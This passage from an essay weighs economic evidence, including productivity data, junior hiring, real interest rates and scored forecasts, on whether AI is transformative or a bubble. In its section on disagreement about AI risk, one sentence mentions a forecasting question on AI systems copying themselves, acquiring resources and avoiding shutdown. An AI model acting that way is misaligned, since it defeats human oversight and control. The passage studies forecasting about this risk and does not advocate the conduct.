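| Final customers spend less than $400 billion a year on AI | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| Rent for chips bought in 2026 has fallen by more than 60% | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
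| At least two large cloud companies write down AI equipment or shorten its assumed life | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| AI shares fall 40% from their peak | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The write-downs have the highest likelihood ratio for overvaluation, about 3.3. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that investors overpaid would raise that to 77% if the write-downs happened and lower it to 37% if they didn't. The other three ratios for overvaluation are between 1.75 and 2.2. Multiplying all four would be a mistake, since disappointing sales could cause every one of these results.

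The write-downs and the fall in share prices have likelihood ratios close to 1 for transformation, so they are weak evidence either way. A company may write down its chips because too few customers want AI, or because much better chips have arrived and AI is spreading faster than ever. Customers' spending is more informative, but even high spending would be limited evidence of transformation. By Goldman Sachs's figures, $1 trillion is about 0.9% of the world's output, so the $404 billion a year that would pay for the 2026 equipment is less than 0.4%. AI could therefore earn investors a large return while falling far short of an industrial revolution. It could also transform the economy and still lose them money if users keep nearly all the benefit, as they have with past technologies.

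Chip rental prices might become an exception. Todd estimates that an H100 can run about ten AI workers of GPT-5's ability. If AI could fully replace people in office jobs, companies would bid up the rent of scarce chips towards what those people earn, perhaps $50 an hour instead of $2. A modest rise would probably mean only a shortage. But if the rent of old chips rose several-fold while the supply of new ones kept multiplying, and final customers were paying the higher rent out of their own earnings, it would be strong evidence that AI was transformative and that the chips' owners had not overpaid.

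## Productivity, jobs and interest rates

If AI took over much of the work that people do now, the change would show up in official statistics. Labour productivity (economic output per hour worked) should rise, and companies should change whom they hire. Government agencies publish these figures on a fixed timetable, and AI companies can't easily manipulate them, but the figures respond slowly.

### Wide but shallow use

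Carollo and colleagues looked for these effects in American data and found that AI's effects on productivity so far appear small and its effects on jobs are mixed. They still expect AI to have large and lasting effects on productivity eventually. American productivity growth has risen in recent years, but they attribute most of the rise to causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

According to 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), a Chinese report on the Federal Reserve paper, more than 40% of American workers use AI at work, but only about 10% do so every day. Companies tend to use it in a few departments, such as IT and marketing, and relatively little in research and development, where it could contribute most to long-run growth.

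Survey estimates of how many companies use AI at all vary widely. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (2026) gives a Census Bureau figure of about 18% at the end of 2025. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports 69% from a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries at about the same time. The gap comes partly from the wording of the questions and partly from how each survey weights companies. For example, if ten firms with 1,000 workers each use AI and 90 firms with five workers each do not, 10% of firms have adopted it, but they employ 96% of the workers. A forecast about adoption has to specify the survey it uses, and daily use by workers would be a better measure than either figure.

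Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found in *AI, Productivity, and Work* that the gains measured in American companies' accounts are smaller than those their executives perceive. Programmers in METR's study similarly overestimated how much AI helped them. The companies' gains seem to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, not from cutting costs.

A rough calculation shows why the national figures have barely moved. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI was involved in about 1.4% of the economy's work in mid-2026. If it halved the time that work takes, it would save 0.7% of all working hours. Spread over the three and a half years since ChatGPT appeared, that is 0.2 percentage points a year.

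### The latest productivity figures

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts productivity growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 4.9%, the highest since 2020. This is an annualised rate, so output per hour rose by about 1.2% in the quarter. The figures cover nonfarm business, which leaves out farms and government.

| Period | Productivity growth, annual rate |
|---|---|
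| Second quarter of 2026, first estimate | 1.4% |
| Third quarter of 2026, first estimate | 3.6% |
| Third quarter of 2026, revised | 4.9% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |

Recent productivity growth looks strong compared with the weak years after 2007 but ordinary compared with the whole period since 1947. Single quarters mean very little. In the first estimates listed by Newsroom America, growth more than doubled from the second quarter to the third. The estimate for the year also changed, from 2.1% in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* to 2.4%.

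Early estimates of productivity growth can change, as they did for the third quarter of 2025. Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* reported growth of 4.9% for that quarter. In March 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised the figure to 5.2% because people had worked fewer hours than it first estimated. The same revision raised average growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% without any change in output. Later revisions must have lowered the third-quarter figure below 4.9%, because the bureau now describes another quarter's 4.9% as the highest rate since 2020.

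Batten dates the productivity pickup to the beginning of 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. Hardly anyone was using AI at work by then, so Carollo and colleagues have good reason to look for causes other than AI. The improvement also hasn't extended to manufacturing, where productivity fell by 0.1% over the latest year and has grown by only 0.3% a year since late 2019.

Labour's share of output, from the same release, fits an AI explanation better. It was 52.7% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, labour's share falls a long way as AI replaces workers. But the American share was already falling in the 2000s, so a new low in 2026 is weak evidence that AI has begun to replace workers.

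Readers should also be careful about comparing these figures with the threshold of 3–5% a year that some economists set for transformative AI. That threshold is for total factor productivity, whereas output per hour also rises when workers simply have more equipment:

growth in output per hour ≈ total factor productivity growth + (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour)

If capital earns 47% of income and capital per hour grows by 2% a year, the increase in capital adds about 0.9 percentage points to annual growth in output per hour. If output per hour grows by 2.4% a year, total factor productivity is therefore growing by about 1.5%, half the lower threshold.

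If yearly productivity growth varies around its trend with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, a three-year average has a standard error of 1.5/√3, or about 0.9 points. Spread evenly over four years, the three scenarios of Korinek and colleagues would add about 0.4, 2.0 and 7.2 points a year to growth. By 2029, the modest scenario's effect would be too small to distinguish from normal variation, the substantial one's would probably be detectable, and the extreme one's would be obvious. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon have a public bet on productivity growth, but the data are so noisy that the outcome depends partly on luck.

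### Slok's comparison

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, looks for the effects of AI in company accounts by comparing the seven largest technology firms with the other 493 companies in the S&P 500 share index. In October 2026, Apollo's *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector* concluded that AI had brought no financial payoff to American companies outside technology. In an earlier version of Slok's comparison, reported by Fortune (2026), profit margins rose from around 15% to 25% at the seven firms between the first quarters of 2023 and 2026, and stayed at around 10% at the other 493.

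Flat profit margins among companies that buy AI are weaker evidence against transformative AI than they look, because competition can hold margins down while a technology spreads. Suppose a company sells a product for $100 that costs $90 to make. AI saves $12 of labour and costs $3, so the product now costs $81. If rivals have the same tools, they may force the price down to $90. The company's margin is still 10%, while its customers save $10 and the AI company receives $3. Nordhaus found that consumers usually get most of the benefit of a new technology, so flat margins among AI's buyers would roughly fit the historical pattern.

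Margins also change for many other reasons. Slok (2026), in *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff*, notes that health-care margins have halved since 2015, a decline that began long before chatbots. The seven technology firms are also an odd comparison group, since several sell AI or the equipment for it. Nvidia's margin reflects how much customers will pay for its chips, not how productively they use them. Slok also compares revenue per worker, but 24/7 Wall St.'s *Are the AI Boom’s Benefits a Big Tech Monopoly?* (2026) points out that Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet cut staff after hiring heavily from 2020 to 2022. Their revenue kept growing, so revenue per employee would have risen even without AI.

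Slok is mainly worried about share prices. In a June note, *AI* (2026), he argued that the value of AI companies depends entirely on the promise that margins at the other 493 companies will eventually rise. "Entirely" is too strong, because the AI company in the example earns its $3 even if its customer's margin doesn't rise. But a company whose profits don't improve may well question the bill, and Slok is right that a delay would hurt investors. The Decoder reports his warning that many AI shares would fall painfully if the gains took five years to arrive instead of five months. A long delay could therefore explain weak productivity figures and still hurt shareholders who expected quick profits.

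### Electric motors and the J-curve

Productivity gains from earlier technologies were slow to appear. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow observed that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) offered electrification as a precedent. Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882, but by 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached about half only around 1920, and manufacturing productivity surged over the next decade.

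Factories were slow to benefit from electricity because they were built around steam. One engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried its power to every machine, so machines had to stand near the shaft. The first factories to electrify often just replaced the engine with a big electric motor, which saved a little fuel. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, in lighter buildings on a single floor. But few owners would tear down a steam-powered factory that still made money.

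A company that gives its staff a chatbot and leaves their jobs unchanged resembles an early electrified factory that replaced its steam engine with one big motor and kept its old layout. AI should spread faster than electricity, though, because it doesn't require a new factory. Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, expects AI's effects to appear in productivity data in five to eight years, which would be between late 2027 and late 2030 if counted from ChatGPT's release. Messer works at an AI company and the estimate is a guess, but it is specific enough to test.

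Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) how a useful technology can even lower measured productivity at first. Companies that adopt it spend time on training, new procedures and better data. These are investments, but statisticians mostly don't count them as output. Imagine a company whose 100 workers make 100 units a year. Ten of them spend a year redesigning the work, and output falls to 90. Measured productivity drops by 10%, although the company has also produced a better way of working. The next year, all 100 workers return to production and make 120 units. Measured productivity jumps by 33%, while the true gain over two years is 20%. A chart of it would look like a J. For the whole economy:

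measured growth ≈ true growth − yearly rise in unmeasured investment (as a share of output)

Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a version of this to computers and software, and estimated that American total factor productivity was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than official figures showed. Messer also cites a 2025 Census Bureau working paper that found the J-shaped pattern among early industrial users of AI, though their systems differed from today's chatbots and agents.

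Daly (2026), in *The AI Moment?*, likewise cautions that transformations take time, and calls for early indicators in the data and in business. Slok is less sure that productivity gains will follow. In a February note quoted by Fortune (2026), he wrote "Maybe there is a J‑curve effect for AI", followed by "Maybe not". His doubt is reasonable, because a company that spends a year on a useless reorganisation also produces less. A dip in productivity alone is therefore about as likely in a bubble as under transformative AI, which gives it a likelihood ratio close to 1.

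The J-curve explanation, that unmeasured investment in training and redesign hides AI's productivity gains, can be tested because it implies how large that investment must be. If AI is adding 2 percentage points a year to growth and measured growth hasn't moved, unmeasured investment must be rising by 2% of output every year. After three years it would be 6% of output higher, more than three times the 1.8% of GDP that Goldman Sachs expects American AI investment to reach in 2026. Companies would have to move a large part of their workforce into training and redesign, which would show up in surveys. Companies' shallow use of AI in a few departments doesn't look like reorganisation on that scale, so the J-curve probably hides only a small gain in 2026.

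The J-curve explanation also implies that the dip in productivity is temporary. Companies that reorganised around AI in 2024 and 2025 should be pulling ahead of similar companies by 2028. If they have stopped investing in the reorganisation and still produce no more per hour than those companies, the explanation has failed for them. A study would have to choose the companies in advance, since it is easy to find successful ones afterwards.

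A return to fast growth could still be temporary, and two years of it wouldn't show whether it would last. Work by Baily, Byrne and colleagues, listed by the San Francisco Fed, distinguishes two kinds of innovation. The effect of some innovations on growth fades once everyone has adopted them, while general-purpose technologies and inventions that improve research can keep growth high.

### From more code to more software

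Programming shows where productivity gains stall, because researchers can count what happens at several steps between a task and a finished product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm whose managers had told them to double their output with AI. The developers doubled their pull requests (proposed changes to a program). The share that later had to be undone did not rise, so quality doesn't seem to have collapsed. But developers told to double their output can also raise the count by splitting their work into smaller pull requests.

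Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not keep up, MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. At the top of that range, developers did more than twice as much coding per release. People still have to review the code, test the product and decide what is worth building. Users also have limited time for new software.

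The gain is smaller still when measured against the whole economy. If software made up 2% of output, producing 30% more of it would give total output a one-time increase of 0.6%. That assumes the extra releases are as valuable as the old ones, which is doubtful given the download figures.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, who think organisations will determine how quickly AI has an effect, would expect this sort of gap. Slow growth up to 2029 would be consistent with their view, but also with AI never becoming transformative. New companies could help distinguish the two, because they have no old procedures to replace and, according to 金融界, younger firms are already more likely to use AI. If old organisations are the main obstacle, companies built around AI should be taking customers from established ones by 2028. If they gain no advantage, the obstacle is more likely to be the AI itself,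 or customers and regulators whom new companies can't avoid.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Employment data offer an earlier signal, because a company can stop hiring long before it reorganises. The best-known evidence is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which uses monthly records from the payroll company ADP covering millions of American workers. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Between late 2022 and July 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 6%, while employment of older workers in the same occupations grew by 6–9%.

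They then compared more and less exposed jobs within the same company in the same month, which removes the effect of anything that influences all jobs at the company equally. The first version of the paper found a 13% relative fall in employment for the youngest workers, and an updated version found 16%, the figure that Carollo and colleagues cite. The falls occurred mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. Part of the 16% is growth in the comparison group, so it doesn't mean that 16% of these workers lost their jobs.

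At about the same time, technology firms stopped a hiring spree, a change in tax law made software development more expensive, and the Federal Reserve raised interest rates sharply in 2022. Advertisements for software developers on the job site Indeed peaked early that year, before ChatGPT was released. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the pattern remains when they leave out technology firms and computing jobs. That answers much of the objection, but comparing jobs within a company can't remove a shock that hits only its junior office staff, for example if the company had hired too many of them in 2021.

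*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Lichtinger and Hosseini, 2025) uses résumés and job advertisements covering 285,000 American companies. It classifies companies as adopting AI if they advertised for people to install it. From early 2023, junior employment at these companies fell relative to other companies, mainly because they hired fewer junior workers, while senior employment kept growing. This ties the fall in junior employment more closely to AI, although a company that recruits AI specialists may be changing in other ways too.

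A Danish study, however, found no detectable effect of chatbots on earnings or hours, and its estimates rule out average effects larger than 1%. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records. Chatbots saved users about 3% of their time. These results conflict less with the American studies than they appear to, because the Danish study mostly measured people who already had jobs, in 2023 and 2024, whereas the American studies found the damage among people trying to get their first one.

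More recent evidence is also mixed. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), economists at Anthropic, found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed American workers. Young people seemed to be starting jobs in exposed occupations about 14% less often than in 2022, but the result was barely statistically significant. In a New York Fed survey described by 金融界, companies facing changes from AI reported retraining staff more often than dismissing them. Carollo and colleagues suggest that beginners are more vulnerable because their tasks are simpler and easier to write down, while experienced workers have knowledge of the company that a model lacks.

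Slok (2026), in *Where Is the AI Jobs Crisis?*, objects that a jobs crisis should reduce vacancies and raise unemployment. In mid-2026, the United States again had more than one vacancy per unemployed worker, and employers had added 172,000 jobs in May. This rules out mass replacement, but not an effect on beginners. If people aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI made up 3% of the workforce, losing 16% of those jobs would reduce total employment by less than 0.5%. National totals are also hard to interpret. Barr (2026), in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, noted that job creation and labour force growth were both near zero in 2025. Low hiring hurts newcomers first, whatever its cause.

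AI probably explains some of the fall in junior hiring, and data from the next three years should show how much. Two other possible causes, companies' correction of their excess hiring in 2021 and the shock of higher interest rates, should be temporary. The hiring gap between young workers in jobs more and less exposed to AI should stop growing if those were the main causes. If AI is the main cause, the gap should keep widening as models improve and spread to workers in their thirties.

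### What interest rates imply

Employment responds to what AI can do now, but interest rates respond to what investors expect. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish, in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, argue that an approaching transformation should push up real rates, meaning interest rates after inflation. They start from a standard relationship:

real rate ≈ impatience + (aversion to uneven consumption × expected growth)

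Impatience is how much people prefer to consume now rather than later, even if they expect to be no richer later. Aversion to uneven consumption is how much they dislike being poor in one period and rich in another. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have little reason to save today, and some would rather borrow, so borrowers have to offer higher interest rates to attract savings. With impatience of 1%, an aversion of 1 and expected growth of 2%, the real rate is 3%. If expected growth rises to 10%, the real rate rises by 8 points to 11%. With an aversion of 2, the same increase in expected growth would raise the real rate by 16 points.

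Chow and colleagues add that people who expected AI to kill them would also have no reason to save, so a very high real interest rate could mean investors expect either great wealth or disaster. A low rate would suggest they expect neither soon.

Yields on inflation-linked government bonds show the real return investors are willing to accept. At the end of 2025, US bonds of this kind yielded about 1.9% a year above inflation over ten years and 2.6% over thirty. The thirty-year rate was about 1.5% in January 2023, when Chow and colleagues first published their argument, so it had risen by about one percentage point, far less than eight.

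Investors who disagree with these prices could make a lot of money if they are right. A thirty-year bond that makes a single inflation-protected payment of $100 at the end is worth about $48 at a real rate of 2.5%, and about $5 at 10.5%. Anyone confident that rates will rise that far can bet against such bonds and expect to gain most of their current price. Chow and colleagues take the low rates as a sign that few investors with large sums to invest are confident of such a rise.

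However, a small probability of transformation would be hard to see in interest rates. If investors think there is a 10% chance of 10% growth and otherwise expect 2%, they expect 2.8% on average. That adds only 0.8 points to the real rate, and other forces move it by more. The ten-year real rate rose from about −1% at the end of 2021 to 1.7% two years later, mainly because the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation.

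Public debt can push up interest rates because governments have to persuade investors to hold more bonds. The US Congressional Budget Office's rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of debt relative to GDP adds about 0.02 percentage points to interest rates. Debt rising by 20% of GDP would add about 0.4 points, enough to be confused with a small AI effect. Debt would have to rise by 400% of GDP to add 8 points.

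The investment boom's effect on interest rates is harder to separate from that of transformative AI. Companies that borrow to build data centres compete with other borrowers for savings, which pushes rates up. EconoTimes' *Jefferson Says AI Investment Is Adding to U.S. Inflation Pressure* (2026) reports a warning from the Federal Reserve's vice chair that AI investment is also adding to demand and inflation, which could lead the central bank to keep rates higher. Real rates could therefore rise by one or two percentage points because companies are building too much, even if AI does not transform the economy.

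Uncertainty about income can lower interest rates and hide an expected boom, because worried people save more as a precaution. In a common version of the model, this lowers the real rate by half the variance of consumption growth times the square of risk aversion. With a risk aversion of 1 and a standard deviation of 20%, which someone worried about losing a career might face, the reduction is 2 percentage points. The distribution of the gains also matters, because if they go to a few owners of AI companies, most savers can't expect to become rich and have no reason to save less.

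In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) found that long-term bond yields typically fell around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. In the simple model, this means that investors lowered their growth expectations or thought extreme outcomes had become less likely. That is not what one would expect if each release had convinced them that a transformation was closer. But the sample included only a few releases, and other news can move bonds in the same weeks.

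Even a clear rise in real interest rates would reflect only what investors believe, and in a bubble they may be wrong. EconoTimes' *Fed chair says super intelligence could reshape growth and jobs* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve is studying scenarios with growth above its long-run average, which the chair stressed are not forecasts. If investors became certain of such growth, real rates would jump whether or not it arrived.

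Interest rates are useful for checking whether investors' beliefs are consistent. High AI share prices alongside low real rates suggest that investors expect AI companies to earn enormous profits without a boom in the wider economy. That is possible if the profits come at the expense of other companies or workers. But someone who defends the share prices by predicting 10% growth should explain why bond investors don't expect it, and should also use a higher discount rate. A profit due in ten years is worth about 24% less at a discount rate of 13% than at 10%, so expected profits would have to be 31% larger to support the same share price.

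### Readings by 2029

One might give these probabilities to results that would be visible by the end of 2029:

| Result | If transformative | If not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| American output per hour grows at least 3.5% a year from the third quarter of 2026 to the third quarter of 2029 | 0.3 | 0.07 | 4.3 |
| Companies that reorganised around AI by 2025 outgrow similar companies in output per hour by 3 points a year | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
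| Relative fall in employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed jobs reaches 30% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Ten-year real rate reaches 5% | 0.15 | 0.03 | 5 |

Someone who gives transformative AI a 40% chance would raise that to 74% if productivity grew that fast, but lower it only to about 33% if it didn't. The difference is even larger for ten-year interest rates. The same person would move up to 77% if rates reached 5%, but down only to about 37% if they didn't. Strong figures in 2029 would therefore be better evidence for transformative AI than weak figures would be against it.

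The second row would matter most for share prices. If companies that reorganised are more productive, they have a reason to keep paying for AI and others have a reason to copy them. If they aren't, sales of AI depend on customers who haven't yet seen a return, and some of them will stop paying.

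## Writing forecasts that can be proved wrong

In February, Fortune (2026) reported Brynjolfsson's estimate that American productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025. The official estimate in March was 2.2%, according to CME Group's *US*, a summary of the government's release. A forecast of at least 2.5% growth would have seemed right in February and wrong in March. To prevent such disputes, a forecast needs resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding whether it came true, using a named source on a set date.

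### From a vague claim to a usable forecast

Nobody can prove the claim "AI will boost productivity" wrong. If growth rises, defenders of the claim can credit AI, and if growth falls, they can say it would have fallen further without AI.

A forecast about "productivity" first has to specify whether it means output per hour or total factor productivity. RAND warns that a temporary surge in investment can raise output per hour without any lasting improvement in technology. Total factor productivity is therefore the better test in principle, but the full-year figure for 2029 won't appear until 2030. Output per hour is published every quarter, but a forecaster who uses it has to allow for the data-centre boom.

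The claim also asserts a cause, which no national statistic can show. It is simpler to forecast growth alone and use the probabilities to argue about causes. With a source, a date and a threshold, the claim becomes "The Bureau of Labor Statistics will report that output per hour in nonfarm business grew by at least 3.5% a year from the third quarter of 2026 to the third quarter of 2029."

People could still disagree about which revision to use. Quartz (2026) reported that the estimate for the first quarter of 2026 fell from 0.8% to 0.3% within weeks. Annual figures are also revised. Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) gave growth for 2024 as 2.7%, and a year later the figure was 3.0%. The forecast should take both the 2026 level and the final level from one named release and ignore later changes, because taking the 2026 level from an older release would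 mix two versions of the series.

The starting quarter is also a problem because growth in the third quarter of 2026 was unusually fast. If output per hour was temporarily 1% above trend that quarter, growth over the next three years would look about 0.3 percentage points a year too slow. Comparing four-quarter averages reduces this error.

The forecast also needs a deadline and a substitute source, because the figure it depends on may never be published. A government shutdown delayed many American statistics in the autumn of 2025.

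The forecaster next has to write down the probabilities, before the data arrive. Output per hour has grown by 2.2% a year since 1947, and a three-year average has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, so without AI the average would reach 3.5% about 7% of the time. Suppose that, if AI is transformative, there is a 30% chance that its effects arrive by 2029 at the pace of Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario. Growth would then be about 4.2% a year, and the three-year average would reach 3.5% about 80% of the time. If the effects come later, the chance stays at 7%. The overall probability if AI is transformative is therefore 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.07, or about 0.29.

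A judge with no stake in the answer should apply the rules. The rules leave very little to judgement, but the judge still has to decide whether a redesigned data series counts as the same one.

Finally, the forecaster lists the excuses that won't count. A believer might say in 2029 that companies' unmeasured investment hid the gains, and a sceptic might say that data-centre construction inflated them. Both could see these possibilities in 2026 and should have allowed for them in their probabilities. An event such as a war that closes Taiwan's chip factories could reasonably cancel the forecast, but only if the forecaster named it beforehand. The full version reads:

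One forecast that could be proved wrong is that output per hour in American nonfarm business will be at least 10.9% higher, on average, in the four quarters to September 2029 than in the four quarters to September 2026 (3.5% a year). Both averages will come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' revised release for the third quarter of 2029. If the bureau hasn't published it by 31 March 2030, the forecast will be judged on the OECD's figure for growth in American GDP per hour worked from 2026 to 2029. A named economist with no money on the outcome will settle any dispute. The forecast will be cancelled if a war stops chip exports from Taiwan for six months, but not because of a recession, a construction boom or unmeasured investment. Its probability is 0.3 if AI is transformative and 0.07 if it isn't.

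### Terms that opponents accepted

People who bet on a forecast tend to find the gaps in it. In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet against the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho on whether, by the end of 2033, American real GDP per person would grow by at least 15% within a year. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. The side betting on fast growth staked $60,000, and the other side staked $240,000. At those odds, both sides break even on average if the chance of such growth is 20%, so betting on it makes sense for anyone who thinks the chance is higher, and betting against it makes sense for anyone who thinks it is lower.

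The terms specify a series from the Bureau of Economic Analysis and measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession wouldn't count. If growth is between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bureau's third estimate for that quarter settles the bet. Later revisions don't reopen a settled bet. If official statistics count AI systems as part of the population, the bettors will still divide by the number of humans. A neutral arbiter will step in if there is a dispute or the series becomes unavailable. The bettors haven't chosen one yet, and it would be easier to do so before a dispute arises.

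The threshold is so high that the fast-growth side could lose even in a world that most economists would call transformed. Korinek and colleagues' most dramatic scenario adds only about 7 points a year on average up to 2030. The odds are also an imperfect guide to beliefs. People who win by betting on explosive growth collect the money when everyone is getting richer. They may value it less then, so they may want better odds than their beliefs require.

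### Scoring

Bets settle a single question, while a score can rate a forecaster over many. The Brier score is the most common one:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

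The formula rewards honesty. If an event really has an 80% chance, a forecaster who gives 80% can expect a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Exaggerating to 100% raises the expected score to 0.20, and so does hedging to 60%. In general, if the true chance is *q* and the forecast is *p*:

expected score = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The first term comes from chance, so no forecaster can avoid it. The second is the penalty for misjudging the probability, and it grows with the square of the error.

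Over a small number of forecasts, luck affects scores more than skill does. If one forecaster correctly gives 80% to a series of events and another gives 60%, the first scores better by an average of 0.04 per forecast. The difference on any one forecast has a standard deviation of 0.16, so it takes about 64 independent forecasts before the gap reaches two standard errors. A handful of forecasts about AI will not reveal who has the best judgement, but they can still show which claim the results favour. If productivity growth reaches 3.5%, the 30% forecast that goes with transformative AI scores 0.49 and the sceptical 7% forecast scores 0.86. If it doesn't, they score 0.09 and 0.005.

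The Brier score barely distinguishes between very small probabilities. If a crash happens, a forecast of 1% scores 0.980 and one of 0.1% scores 0.998, although the second forecaster thought a crash ten times less likely. The logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, penalises the second forecaster much more heavily. It is also better for comparing two competing claims, because the difference between two people's logarithmic scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between their views.

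A hit rate is much less informative when the forecasts have no probabilities attached. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own yearly predictions and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Publishing the misses is admirable and unusual. But readers can't tell whether the 48% hit rate is excellent, as it would be for long shots, or poor, as it would be for near-certainties.

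### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens first. If the condition isn't met, the forecast isn't scored.

If productivity growth stays weak until 2029, the reason may be that AI stopped improving or that organisations were slow to use it. A conditional forecast can separate these explanations. It gives the probability that output per hour will pass the 3.5% test if the capability of leading models grows at least 1.8 times as fast as in METR's baseline period. If capability does grow that fast, stalled AI can't explain weak productivity. Someone who sees organisations as the obstacle might put the probability at 10%, while someone who expects capable AI to overcome that obstacle might put it at 40%.

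Conditional forecasts don't show what causes what. If cloud companies cut their investment by a third in some year, AI revenue would probably disappoint that year, but mainly because disappointing revenue would have prompted the cuts. A high probability of disappointing revenue given such cuts wouldn't mean that the cuts make customers buy less.

### Questions that would change both sides' minds

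Opponents can use conditional forecasts to find out what evidence would matter to them. Each person writes down a probability for the large claim, then what it would become after a yes and after a no to some nearer question. The numbers have to fit together:

belief now = P(yes) × belief after yes + P(no) × belief after no

Someone who gives transformative AI a 40% chance, and would move to 67% if the indicator resolves yes or 25% if it resolves no, must give yes about a 36% chance, because 0.36 × 67% + 0.64 × 25% ≈ 40%. People often find that their probabilities don't fit this equation, which usually means they haven't thought the question through.

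The Brier score can also measure how useful a question is. This person gives the large claim a 40% probability, so their expected score on it is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Learning the answer to the question would lower that to 0.20 on average, about 17% of the way to certainty. The same calculation for rising investment, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, gives less than 2%.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group put the chance at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. They spent weeks looking for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being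 shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about one point on average.

The arithmetic makes that discouraging result less surprising. Suppose one person gives transformative AI a 70% chance and another gives it 20%. They agree that an indicator has a 60% chance of coming true if AI is transformative and a 20% chance if it isn't. If it comes true, they move to 88% and 43%. If it doesn't, they move to 54% and 11%. The gap of 50 points shrinks only to about 45 or 43, even though both have changed their minds a lot. Three independent indicators of this strength, all coming true, would take them to 98% and 87%. People who disagree strongly therefore need several unrelated questions, and they should agree on the likelihood ratios before they see any answers. Also, most of the evidence about a catastrophe by 2100 will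 arrive after 2030, whereas much of the evidence about AI's economic value should arrive by 2029.

### Signs of progress without thresholds

In January 2025, the software engineer Steve Newman described a slow and a fast path to AI that could do more than 95% of economic work, and listed signs that would show which path the world was on. On the fast path, reasoning models would keep improving and extend to problems without clear right answers. Agents would be widely used and resist attempts to trick them. Companies beyond the early enthusiasts would adopt AI, and at least one breakthrough as important as reasoning models would occur each year. Newman argued that the fast path should bring major progress on many of these signs in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026.

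Newman described both paths in detail, so most signs on the list come with an idea of what their absence would mean. But few have a number that could settle whether they occurred. One sign was that capital spending would keep growing geometrically, but that would be true at 5% a year as well as at 100%. Another was a breakthrough a year, but the list has no test for what counts as a breakthrough. In December 2026, an optimist could mark nearly every item as achieved, while a sceptic could reply that agents still fail at many ordinary jobs. A measurable version of the spending sign might have required the four largest cloud companies to raise their combined capital expenditure by at least 40% in both 2025 and 2026, according to their annual accounts.

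One reader came closer to a forecast by giving a 20% chance that by January 2027 AI would make OpenAI's researchers as productive as if they worked ten times faster. The reader then asked whether that would change Newman's mind about the fast path, which is how opponents should look for a decisive question. Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 times for Anthropic's researchers suggests that the tenfold speedup won't happen, but the forecast names no source that would settle it, and there is no agreed way to measure the speedup.

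### A goal that its owner defined and judged

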